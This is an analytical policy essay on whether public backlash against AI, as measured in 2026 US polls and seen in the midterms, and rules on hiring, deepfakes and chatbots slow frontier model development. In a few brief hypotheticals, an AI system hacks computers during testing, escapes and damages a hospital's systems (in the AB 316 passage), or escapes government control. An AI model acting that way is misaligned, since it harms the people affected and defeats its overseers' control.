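Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in a 2023 contest essay that moral condemnation could slow AI more than any law. He criticized AGI forecasts for focusing on technical difficulty and assuming that funding and talent would keep growing. He expected unemployment, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to make people see AI research as evil.

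Once they did, Miller thought, researchers used to admiration would move to respectable jobs in video games or cybersecurity. Investors would avoid the laboratories and any larger company associated with them. Suppliers of chips, cloud computing, banking and legal services would stop serving the laboratories to protect their own reputations. Politicians would find it easier to pass restrictions, and ordinary people would report anyone who broke them.

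This argument differs from the others because people who feel moral disgust at a company don't distinguish between its products and its frontier work. An engineer whose friends despise her employer may quit the company whether she works on products or frontier research. An investor who sells the company's shares also gives up a stake in both.

Stigma would have to be severe to slow frontier work, though. Miller imagined landlords turning researchers away and parents disowning their children. The dislike of AI that polls show is far milder. Stigma would also fall on alignment researchers, many of whom work for the companies being condemned. If they left at the same rate as everyone else, development might slow without much more alignment research getting done. The people most troubled by their company's work might leave first.

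Milder hostility could still work through three mechanisms, according to people who see it as useful:

- **Permission to speak.** Employees, journalists and officials may be more willing to challenge a company when they expect the public to support them. A century ago, journalists who attacked America's industrial monopolies drew on popular resentment and added to it, which helped Theodore Roosevelt act against them.
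- **Lip service that becomes binding.** A company that promises caution to please the public gives investors, activists and regulators something to hold it to. ExxonMobil published reports on its climate risks in 2018, after years of resistance and sustained pressure from investors.
- **Friction.** Hostile voters give city councils, state attorneys general and legislators a reason to pursue AI companies. Even a failed bill may lead a company to spend more on precautions.

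Permission for employees to speak seems the most relevant to frontier work, because they know about internal use that outsiders cannot see. Lip service is weaker, because ExxonMobil could publish its reports and go on producing oil. Friction would fall mainly on products, and a company could respond by hiring lawyers and publicists. If the company instead moved people and computing power to safety work, friction might help alignment even without slowing capabilities. Whether lost sales would force a company to cut research depends on how much of that research its customers pay for.

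### Benefits and rivalry between states

Readers who replied to Miller doubted that stigma could outweigh the benefits of AI. One contrasted AI with human cloning, which had uncertain gains and required specialized technology, whereas chips are used throughout the economy and "doing AI" is harder to define. Another noted that AI research is easier to do privately than nuclear or genetic research, which may require controlled materials, human subjects or high-security laboratories.

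Miller answered that the benefits of AGI were speculative and that once stigma leads people to regard a field as evil, they stop believing in its promises. He cited intelligence research and behavior genetics, which he thinks could have brought large benefits if political hostility had not held them back. These fields are less like AI than he suggests. Critics could obstruct them by cutting off government grants and access to leading journals, while an AI company can pay for research with sales and private investment. People who use AI every day also have their own evidence of what it can do for them.

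The other main objection was that at least one government would come to see AGI as necessary for national security. Miller answered that the United States was the only significant competitor in 2023, so American companies could end the race by stopping. This argument holds only as long as no other country is close behind. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 80% of Chinese respondents were excited about products and services that use AI, compared with 34% of Americans, so a global stigma would have to develop despite very different public attitudes.

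Klee thought China might slow down for its own reasons. If Western officials began to fear that AI could escape government control, he expected Chinese officials to take the threat seriously too. He pointed to China's crackdown on its technology companies and its strict pandemic lockdowns as evidence that it will give up economic growth to protect political control. But a government that feared losing control to AI might also decide to build AGI itself and keep it from everyone else.

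*The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* argues that the effect of backlash on frontier work depends on how strongly leaders believe they are in a race for survival. Anger over jobs, children and deepfakes could slow AI, according to the essay, as long as Washington sees China mainly as a technological competitor. If leaders come to see the race as existential, security concerns could override even strong public pressure at home. The author also doubts that a coalition based on such anger would object to developing AI as well as to deploying it. This doubt is somewhat more credible because the author favors slowing AI.

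### What each route predicts

The three routes lead to different expectations about laws and company behavior.

| Route | What we should see if it works | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An accident redirects anger | Legislators who had focused on products start proposing limits on training or internal use soon after an accident | They respond only with rules on the particular product or type of misuse |
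| Product rules lead to frontier rules | Agencies and reporting systems set up for products take on frontier models | Product regulators never gain wider powers, or frontier rules develop separately |
| Costs reduce research | Companies that lose customers, staff or investors train fewer models or spend less on research than they planned | Companies absorb the losses and keep to their research plans |

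A frontier rule that passes during a backlash does not by itself confirm either legal route, because experts might have won the same rule by quiet lobbying, as some of Barnett's readers thought they had in 2023. The evidence would be stronger if the rule's supporters in the legislature had previously worked on chatbots or deepfakes, or had changed their position after an accident.

A company's research spending is better compared with its earlier plans than with the previous year's budget, because spending can rise every year and still be lower than it would have been without the backlash. A company might also cut research spending for reasons unrelated to public anger, for instance because investors had lost confidence in the whole industry's profits.

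## What people object to and how much it sways their votes

The argument that backlash leaves frontier work untouched starts from the claim that people react to harms they can see. American polls from 2026 only partly support this. Opposition to data centers, which are among the most visible parts of AI, has grown fastest, but many people also worry about hacking, the speed of development and even extinction. In November, pollsters reached very different conclusions about how much these worries affect elections.

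### Which worries people have

General questions about AI mostly measure mood. In March 2026, NBC News found that 26% of voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. In September, 70% of more than 7,000 adults told NBC they were more worried than excited about AI, according to KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026). Neither result shows whether people had chatbots, layoffs or frontier training in mind.

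In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The share was 65% for AI eliminating many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make decisions without it, 54% for greater economic inequality and 33% for human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

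The worries about jobs, decisions and inequality are about how people use AI, but a model could hack into computers during testing, before any customer had used it. Hacking, the worry that most people shared, therefore bears fairly directly on frontier models. So does extinction, which worried a third of the public, a large share for a danger nobody has experienced. But Ipsos supplied the list of risks, so people who would never have brought up hacking themselves could still agree that the risk is high. The list also left out deepfakes and harm to children, so the poll doesn't show how those complaints rank against the others.

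In the same poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but people split almost evenly on whether it was good or bad for them personally. If bad experiences with AI products were the main source of anger, we would expect people to rate AI's effect on themselves about as badly as its effect on society. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports a similar pattern from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. A majority of people said they used AI at least once a day, yet its favorability had dropped sharply since December. People seem to object mainly to what AI is doing, or might do, to the country. This is consistent with the first premise if the harms it covers include those people see in the news as well as those they experience.

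In an Economist/YouGov poll of May 2026, more than 70% of Americans also said that AI was moving too fast, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). In 2025, Gallup found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. These results look like the best evidence that the public would accept a slowdown of frontier work, but people could have agreed for other reasons. YouGov asked about speed rather than waiting for people to mention it, and "too fast" could describe the spread of AI through schools and offices as easily as the improvement of the models. Gallup's question combined safety with data security, so somebody worried only about leaked medical records had a reason to agree. The only drawback it mentioned was slower development, which many people may not see as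 a drawback.

Other poll questions are worded in ways that encourage a particular answer. Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) reports that 3,000 midterm voters, asked to choose between two positions on each of several issues, favored more regulation to protect against AI's risks and threats by 48 points. Few people would oppose protection from threats, so the wording may have increased support. Still, a plainer question got a similar result. In a survey of 1,320 adult citizens from 16 June to 19 July, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026). A majority probably does favor more regulation, but these questions don't establish what it wants the government to regulate.

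When people talk more freely, they tend to raise more personal concerns. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports on a Newsweek webinar in which two political professionals described what they had heard from voters. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that people in focus groups called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns, had met young union members in Michigan who feared that AI would eliminate the careers they were starting. He thought a general loss of control upset voters more than any particular thing AI had done. Nobody in these accounts complained about training or internal use. But the accounts are secondhand recollections, and a survey that asked people to name their own worries would be better evidence.

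The strongest support for the first premise is how opinion changed over time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to a data center in people's own area rose 12 points to 61% over the four months to July 2026, while the share who expected AI to harm the country over the next ten years stayed at 39%. Boudreau's finding that AI had become less popular doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because it covers a longer period and a different question.

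The two kinds of opposition are still linked. Voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose having a data center nearby, while those who expect it to help society are more open to one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). This may be because a data center is the part of AI that a town can refuse.

### What people mean when they condemn "AI"

The word "AI" makes all these results harder to interpret. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, argue that the word doesn't refer to any single, well-defined thing. A speaker can move from a piece of software to a data center to a hypothetical superintelligence without noticing. Their examples come from protests. Vandals graffitied the walls of Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, with a call to burn data centers, and posters at other protests have shown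 killer robots, surveillance cameras and statistics on how much water chatbots use.

Luccioni and LaCroix separate this problem from two others: people have no agreed criteria for what counts as artificial intelligence, and the technologies called AI may not share any underlying nature. They conclude that policy to govern "AI" will necessarily fail if the word doesn't refer to a unified class of technologies. This seems too strong, because a legislature can define what it is regulating, whatever voters mean by the word.

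Their argument is more convincing as a warning about polls. If 68% of people want more regulation of "AI", a legislator can claim to have satisfied them by passing either a chatbot law or a frontier rule, and the chatbot law will usually be easier to pass.

Luccioni and LaCroix also hold that AI executives encourage fear of catastrophe because it makes their products seem powerful, and that this fear distracts people from the harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about immediate harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or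 about AI's benefits. All then rated their concern about various effects of AI.

Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. At least for people who have just read a few headlines, then, worrying more about one danger of AI doesn't seem to reduce worry about another.

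People who hope to gain time for alignment research have the reverse worry, that stories about chatbots and deepfakes will crowd out concern about frontier models. The experiments make this somewhat less plausible, since headlines about catastrophe didn't reduce concern about immediate harms, and the same probably holds in reverse. But they don't rule it out, because immediate harms were already the stronger concern, and months of news about them might have a different effect from a few headlines about catastrophe. The experiments also measured only people's stated concerns, so they can't show whether attention to chatbots would keep legislatures from taking up frontier models.

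### Why the midterm polls disagree

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, and voters backed restrictions on data centers in nearly all local ballot measures on the subject. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. A week later, Buchanan said that AI had come last among the things that drove people's votes in Cygnal's post-election poll, at 1%.

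Both figures can be right. NBC had voters rate each issue separately, so they could call every one crucial. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. Adding the 56% for AI and data centers gives 382%, so the average voter gave that rating to nearly four of the five issues.

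When voters can choose only one issue, the biggest issues take most of the responses. The polling firm SSRS asked more than 79,000 people a question of this kind. According to Estado de Minas' *Economia e democracia foram os temas mais importantes para americanos nas eleições* (2026), 39% chose the economy, 32% the state of democracy and 14% immigration, which left about 15% for everything else.

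Suppose that 56 of every 100 voters consider AI a major factor in their vote, but 55 of those 56 care more about prices or corruption. A poll that asks voters to rate each issue would find that 56% consider AI a major factor, while a poll that asks them to choose their top issue would find that 1% choose AI.

Other polls suggest that the form of the question explains most of the gap. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,765 adults, taken in the last days before the election, asked people both to choose their top issue and to rate the importance of limiting data centers. According to *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026), 48% of registered voters chose the cost of living as their top issue, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, leaving 13% for all other answers. Yet 42% of registered voters said that limiting data centers was very important or the most important issue. Napolitan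 News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in May about candidates' views on data centers, without naming a competing issue, and got an even higher figure. NBC's own October poll asked voters to choose one issue, as Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out, and very few chose AI data centers.

The table paraphrases the questions and lists the results from highest to lowest.

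| What pollsters asked | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| How important are candidates' views on data centers to your vote? | 71% very or somewhat important | Napolitan News |
| How much did candidates' positions on data centers influence your vote? | 57% a lot or some | Lundry |
| How big a factor were AI and data centers in your vote for Congress? | 56% crucial or major | Lundry |
| How important is limiting data center construction? | 42% very important or the most important | *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* |
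| Did candidates' positions on data centers influence your vote at all? | 33% yes | Lundry |
| Which issue is the most important? (NBC, October) | 3% AI data centers | Reason |
| Which issue is the most important in your vote? (TrueDot, October) | 3% data centers | Lundry |
| What drove your vote? | 1% AI | Mills |

The 57% and 33% results come from a single experiment by the polling firm TrueDot, which surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October. TrueDot randomly split its sample in half and asked one half directly how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions had any influence at all, and many said no. The 24-point difference suggests that rating questions lead people to overstate an issue's influence on their vote. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low figure, but random assignment makes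 the comparison between the halves hard to dismiss, and NBC's 3% matches TrueDot's.

Questions that let voters choose only one issue, by contrast, probably understate how much AI matters to them. According to Reason, voters' main worry about data centers is higher electricity prices. A voter with that worry may well choose the cost of living as the top issue, and one who fears losing a job to AI may choose the economy. But AI does not do especially well even when voters can choose several issues. Navigator let its 3,000 midterm voters choose five. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) lists six issues that at least 30% of them selected, from inflation at 60% to immigration at 30%, and AI is not among them.

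But AI has been growing more important to the public. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* ranked AI 30th of 40 issues but found that it was gaining importance faster than any other. Respondents had to compare issues with one another, a method called maxdiff, so they couldn't call everything important. Boudreau reports that by September, 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, more than twice the share in December. AI's low ranking in 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to the next election.

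It is also unclear how many votes the issue changed. Polls give little support to the view of Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute, who told Reuters that the results looked more like a referendum on AI than on President Trump, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted for Republican candidates. The polling firm J.L. Partners attributed ten points of the 15-point swing toward Democrats to changes in who turned out and five to people switching sides, according to Yeni Şafak's *Over a third of Trump's 2024 voters skipped midterms* (2026). Anger about AI could have affected turnout, but 48% of Democratic voters in that poll described their vote as one against Trump.

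Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, though Reason magazine suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centers, making it harder for Democrats to stand out. That seems plausible, since an issue both parties agree on can change what politicians do without affecting who wins.

### What this means for pressure on legislators

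If only 1% to 3% of voters put AI first, most legislators can ignore it without losing their seats, except in close races. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate seat by about five points after attacking his opponent over data centers. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so 3% of voters switching would have been enough to decide that race. That is an upper limit on the issue's effect, because many people who put data centers first would have voted for Brown anyway.

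The 56% figure suggests a different kind of pressure, in which a legislator can vote to restrict AI without much fear of a public reaction and may look out of touch by opposing restrictions. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", lost even though he said before the election that it would stop issuing new permits for data centers, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

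This sort of pressure gives lawmakers little guidance on what a law should contain. NBC asked about AI and data centers together, so the 56% may include people worried about their electricity bills as well as people worried about superintelligence. Voters can see whether a data center gets built, but they can't easily see whether a frontier rule covers internal use. Under Culpepper's theory, AI developers should therefore lose more often on data centers than on frontier rules.

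Mills reports that when Cygnal's poll asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers. That is hostility toward the companies as well as their products, and a legislator could respond by regulating how companies train or use models internally. Voters who wanted a crackdown may not have had such a rule in mind, but they would have little reason to object to it.

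Politicians also act on their own reading of an election, whether or not the polls support it. Citing the NBC exit poll, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI, though its shape is unclear. They also report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill on frontier developers to add audits of recursive self-improvement, meaning research automation with little human involvement. Few voters can have been thinking of such audits on election day, but Trahan already had a bill, as the European Parliament did when Snowden's revelations made privacy a public issue.

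## What rules on hiring, deepfakes and chatbots require

Legislators were responding to complaints about AI well before the 2026 midterms. If backlash doesn't affect frontier development, their laws on hiring software, deepfakes and chatbots should have little effect on how companies train models or use them internally. One way to check is to ask whether each law would bind a company that trains a frontier model and uses it only for its own research and engineering.

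The test mentions research and engineering because an AI laboratory is also an employer. If a laboratory used an unreleased model to screen job applicants, a law on hiring software would apply to it. But the laboratory could obey that law and still have the same model write training code, so the law would not lengthen the alignment window.

### Hiring and firing

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers and employment agencies that use software to score or rank candidates. An independent auditor must have checked the software for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the software on them.

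The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the software selects people from that group by the highest rate for any group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

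Under Illinois HB 3773, in force since January 2026, an employer violates the state's civil rights law if its use of AI in hiring, promotion or firing has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It also violates the law if it doesn't tell workers that it is using AI for these purposes. The employer is responsible even if another company made the model.

California has had more trouble passing such a law. In 2025, the legislature approved a bill on the use of AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and firing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting to notice requirements for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced SB 947 in 2026, sponsored by the state's labor federation. The Assembly passed it 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, according to McNerney's office.

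CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that SB 947 would bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. Employers that relied primarily on such systems would have to provide human review, notify workers and give them access to data. The bill covers how an employer decides to fire someone, but not whether it may replace that person with AI. A laboratory could lay off engineers because its model now does their work, as long as a human made the decision.

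### How Colorado's law shrank

Colorado's first AI law put more responsibility on developers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers of "high-risk" systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like, to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. A developer could gain a legal presumption of reasonable care by meeting certain conditions, including giving information to the organizations that used its system, which the law calls deployers, according to Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Deployers had their own duties. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024, and its main duties were due to begin in February 2026.

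Businesses heavily criticized Colorado's AI law. In 2025, its original sponsor proposed reducing the duties on deployers, but the negotiations failed and legislators postponed the law's start date instead, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* gives the new date as 30 June 2026. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Colorado's was the only one it named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

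In April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the act. The Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the act required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes, but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Colorado's Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines. On 27 April, a magistrate judge paused enforcement until the court ruled on a motion that xAI had yet to file, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

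Legislators introduced a replacement four days later. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 on 7 May and the House 57 to 6 on 9 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. The bill could move this fast because a bipartisan committee had already recommended the changes, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Europe's privacy law also benefited from a proposal prepared in advance, but Colorado's proposal weakened the rules.

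The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from January 2027 and relies mainly on notices. Developers must give deployers documents describing a system's intended uses, known limits and categories of training data. Deployers must tell people when they use such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person can ask for corrections to their data and for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

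Colorado's new law no longer requires companies to report discrimination risks to the attorney general, assess a system's impact, or have a risk management policy, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*), but the legislature set aside only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

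Some changes weakened the law, but the replacement also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) advises businesses to review their AI contracts immediately.

The new law also specifies that a company is not a "developer" if it builds a system for internal purposes and doesn't let anyone else use it for decisions about people. Research has a similar exemption. A public chatbot can also be exempt if its maker doesn't market it for such decisions and has a usage policy that forbids them, so a frontier developer could avoid most of these duties by adding this prohibition to its terms of use.

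It is hard to tell whether the lawsuit, federal pressure or business opposition did most to shrink the act, but none of them required a change in public opinion about AI. Culpepper's theory would predict this outcome for a subject few voters follow. Colorado also enacted a chatbot law in 2026, and that contrast fits the theory too. The episode counts against the hope that product rules will lead to frontier rules. The attorney general's staff would have learned about AI systems from risk reports and impact assessments, but the state gave these up before anyone had learned much from them.

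### Deepfakes

Most deepfake laws punish people for what they do with AI. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. The maximum prison term is two years, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalize those that don't.

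A company that trains an image model but shows no one its output has no duty under this act. State laws are similar. Texas, for example, requires AI apps and websites that host sexual deepfakes to remove them within 72 hours of a reasonable request, according to MultiState.

The European Union is going further by regulating the systems that make the images. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026. Violating the AI Act's most serious prohibitions carries a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines that large could persuade the maker of a general-purpose image generator to change the model itself.

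The internal-use test is harder to apply to the AI Act than to the American law. The Act's general terms treat a company's own use of a system as putting it into service, but exempt research, testing and development before the system goes on the market. A company could therefore break the law by using an unreleased model to make the banned images, but not by using it to design training experiments.

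### Chatbots

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, applies to operators of companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a human-like relationship with the user. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break and take measures to prevent sexual content. Customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants are exempt. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

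New York's 2025 law on AI companions requires operators to have a protocol for responding to users who express thoughts of self-harm, and to remind all users regularly that they are not talking to a person. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for violations.

Other states soon passed similar laws, most of them building on California's and New York's. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 14 new laws on companion chatbots or similar products by 1 July, eight from states under full Republican control and six from states under full Democratic control. Republican-backed bills are more likely to include strong age checks and parental oversight. Connecticut, Georgia and Washington require hourly reminders to minors that the chatbot isn't human (Gluck and Fryc, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026). Oregon lets individuals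 sue (Engine, *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, 2026).

Congress has moved more slowly. The tracker by Gluck and Fryc lists no enacted federal chatbot law, but it does list a children's bill, the KIDS Act, that passed the House, and two more that passed committees. A fourth bill, the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to check users' ages. All four bills would apply to companies that offer chatbots to the public.

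China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 covered services for the public that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable customizable humanlike agents before the rules took effect, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). Disabling these agents would not stop either company's researchers from using the underlying models.

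The table applies the internal-use test to each measure. A dash replaces the penalty for the two bills, SB 947 and the GUARD Act.

| Law or bill | Who must comply | What triggers the duty | Penalty | Would it bind a company that uses its model only for research and engineering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Using software to screen candidates | Up to $500, then up to $1,500 | No |
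| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers | Using AI in decisions about workers | Remedies under the state's Human Rights Act | No |
| California SB 947 | Employers | Using software to discipline or fire workers | — | No |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Developers and deployers | Building or using a system for important decisions about people | Up to $20,000 per violation | No |
| Colorado's 2026 replacement | Developers and deployers | Same, with exemptions for research and internal purposes | Up to $20,000 per violation | No |
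| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Publishers of images; platforms | Publishing an image; receiving a removal request | Up to two or three years in prison; federal penalties for platforms | No |
| EU ban on intimate imagery | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Supplying or using a system for banned purposes | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | No |
| California SB 243 | Chatbot operators | Offering a companion chatbot in California | At least $1,000 per violation in private suits | No |
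| New York's companion law | Chatbot operators | Offering an AI companion in New York | Up to $15,000 a day | No |
| State chatbot laws of 2026 | Mostly chatbot operators | Offering a chatbot to the public | Varies by state | No |
| GUARD Act | Companies that offer chatbots | Offering a chatbot to the public | — | No |
| China's rules (from the draft) | Service providers | Offering a human-like service in China | Orders to correct violations or suspend the service | No |

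These answers support the third step of the argument, that rules apply when a company sells an AI system or when somebody uses it on people. A few laws outside the table are exceptions. California's SB 53, the frontier rule described earlier, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Another California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. If an unreleased model escaped and damaged a hospital's computers, its developer could not use that defense. But AB 316 applies only after somebody has been harmed, and it sets no limits on training.

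### When a product rule changes how a model is trained

A company can respond to a product rule by changing its model, which might slow the development of more capable ones. The Justice Department made the related argument that Colorado's 2024 act distorted what AI models produce, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026). A duty to prevent discrimination could well lead a developer to retrain a model it sells to employers, but the developer could still keep the original for its own research.

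Companies have even more choice in how they comply with chatbot rules. To meet SB 243's requirement on self-harm, an operator could add a filter that detects talk of suicide and displays a crisis line, without changing the model. It could also train the model to handle these conversations better, but developers usually do such work late in training, after the model has acquired most of its general abilities. Chen and colleagues' agents repaired small models quickly, which suggests that correcting a narrow fault takes little work compared with training a model from scratch, though frontier models need far more computation than those small ones.

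Rules on training data could affect frontier development more. Gluck and Fryc's tracker has a category for limits on the data that chatbot providers may use for further training. A ban on using children's conversations would probably have little effect on research automation, which depends more on skills such as coding. Extending the ban to all users' conversations would hinder developers more, because these records show where a model fails.

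China's draft came closest to regulating frontier development. It required providers of human-like services to manage the data they used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, and to assess the safety of any synthetic (AI-generated) data. A company is unlikely to train a separate frontier model just for a companion app, so these checks could apply to its main model. The company could still avoid them by withdrawing the app.

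Brennen describes a California bill that would require companion-chatbot companies to assess risks before deployment. The assessment might delay a product's release without interrupting internal use.

Product rules probably slow frontier research mainly by taking up the time of staff who would otherwise work on it. Suppose that complying with them takes 1% of a company's research effort and that progress slows by the same proportion. The 24-month window in the earlier illustration would then grow by about a week. The 1% is invented, but even 5% would add little more than a month. Some of the work might also help alignment a little, because companies would get practice in making models behave as intended.

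### How many state laws address frontier developers

Counts of state laws suggest that few of the less prominent ones regulate frontier development. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, found in *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* that 144 of the 1,208 AI bills introduced in 2025 became law. Of those laws, 67 (47%) dealt with deepfakes. Only 28 placed duties on private companies that build or use AI, and most of these were limited to a particular industry or use.

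That year, California and New York passed the only two laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. Their share of the total depends on which laws one counts.

| Count | AI laws | Frontier laws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, all of 2025 | 144 | 2 | 1.4% |
| MultiState, 2025, only laws with duties for private companies | 28 | 2 | 7% |
| Future of Privacy Forum, 2023–2025, laws affecting private developers and users of AI | 27 | 2 | 7% |
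| Brennen, 2026 up to 1 July | 109 | 1 | 0.9% |

The third row combines the total in the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) with the list by subject in its *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026). The single law in the last row is Connecticut's, which protects whistleblowers at frontier developers but doesn't require the developers to assess risks or report incidents. Illinois legislators had also passed a frontier bill by then, and counting it would double the 2026 share to about 2%. Brennen uses a broader definition of AI laws than MultiState, with 159 for 2025, so the rows don't show a year-to-year trend.

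Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and one demanding law in California could affect them more than 67 laws on deepfakes. The counts are better evidence of what legislators spend their time on than of how much the laws matter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) classified 210 bills that would regulate industry and found that 2.9%, or about six, were about frontier or foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build products. Two frontier laws passed that year, so there seem to be few such laws because legislators proposed few, not because the bills failed unusually often.

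California's experience also gives little support to the idea that rules on products lead to rules on frontier models. Its legislature passed SB 1047, the frontier bill that Newsom vetoed, in 2024, a year before SB 243. Senator Scott Wiener wrote the frontier bills SB 1047 and SB 53, and a different senator, Steve Padilla, wrote SB 243.

States had more reasons than public anger to turn to regulating chatbots in 2026. Gluck and Fryc say that well-publicized incidents often motivate chatbot bills, which fits the argument that people react to harms they can see. But Trump's December order also exempted state laws on child safety, among other subjects. Brennen thinks this may have steered legislators toward child safety, though he adds that it would probably have attracted attention anyway. Broad protections against algorithmic discrimination, which had no such exemption, almost completely collapsed.

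## Whether copyright claims and lost sales slow training

Even if product rules don't restrict internal research, complaints about AI products could slow frontier training indirectly. Copyright owners object to training itself, so a court that agreed with them could restrict it before a company had sold anything. AI companies could also have less money for chips if customers and investors turned against them.

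### What courts have decided about training

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had copied to train Claude. Judge William Alsup held in 2025 that training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He held that building a central library from pirated copies was not fair use, according to The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026).

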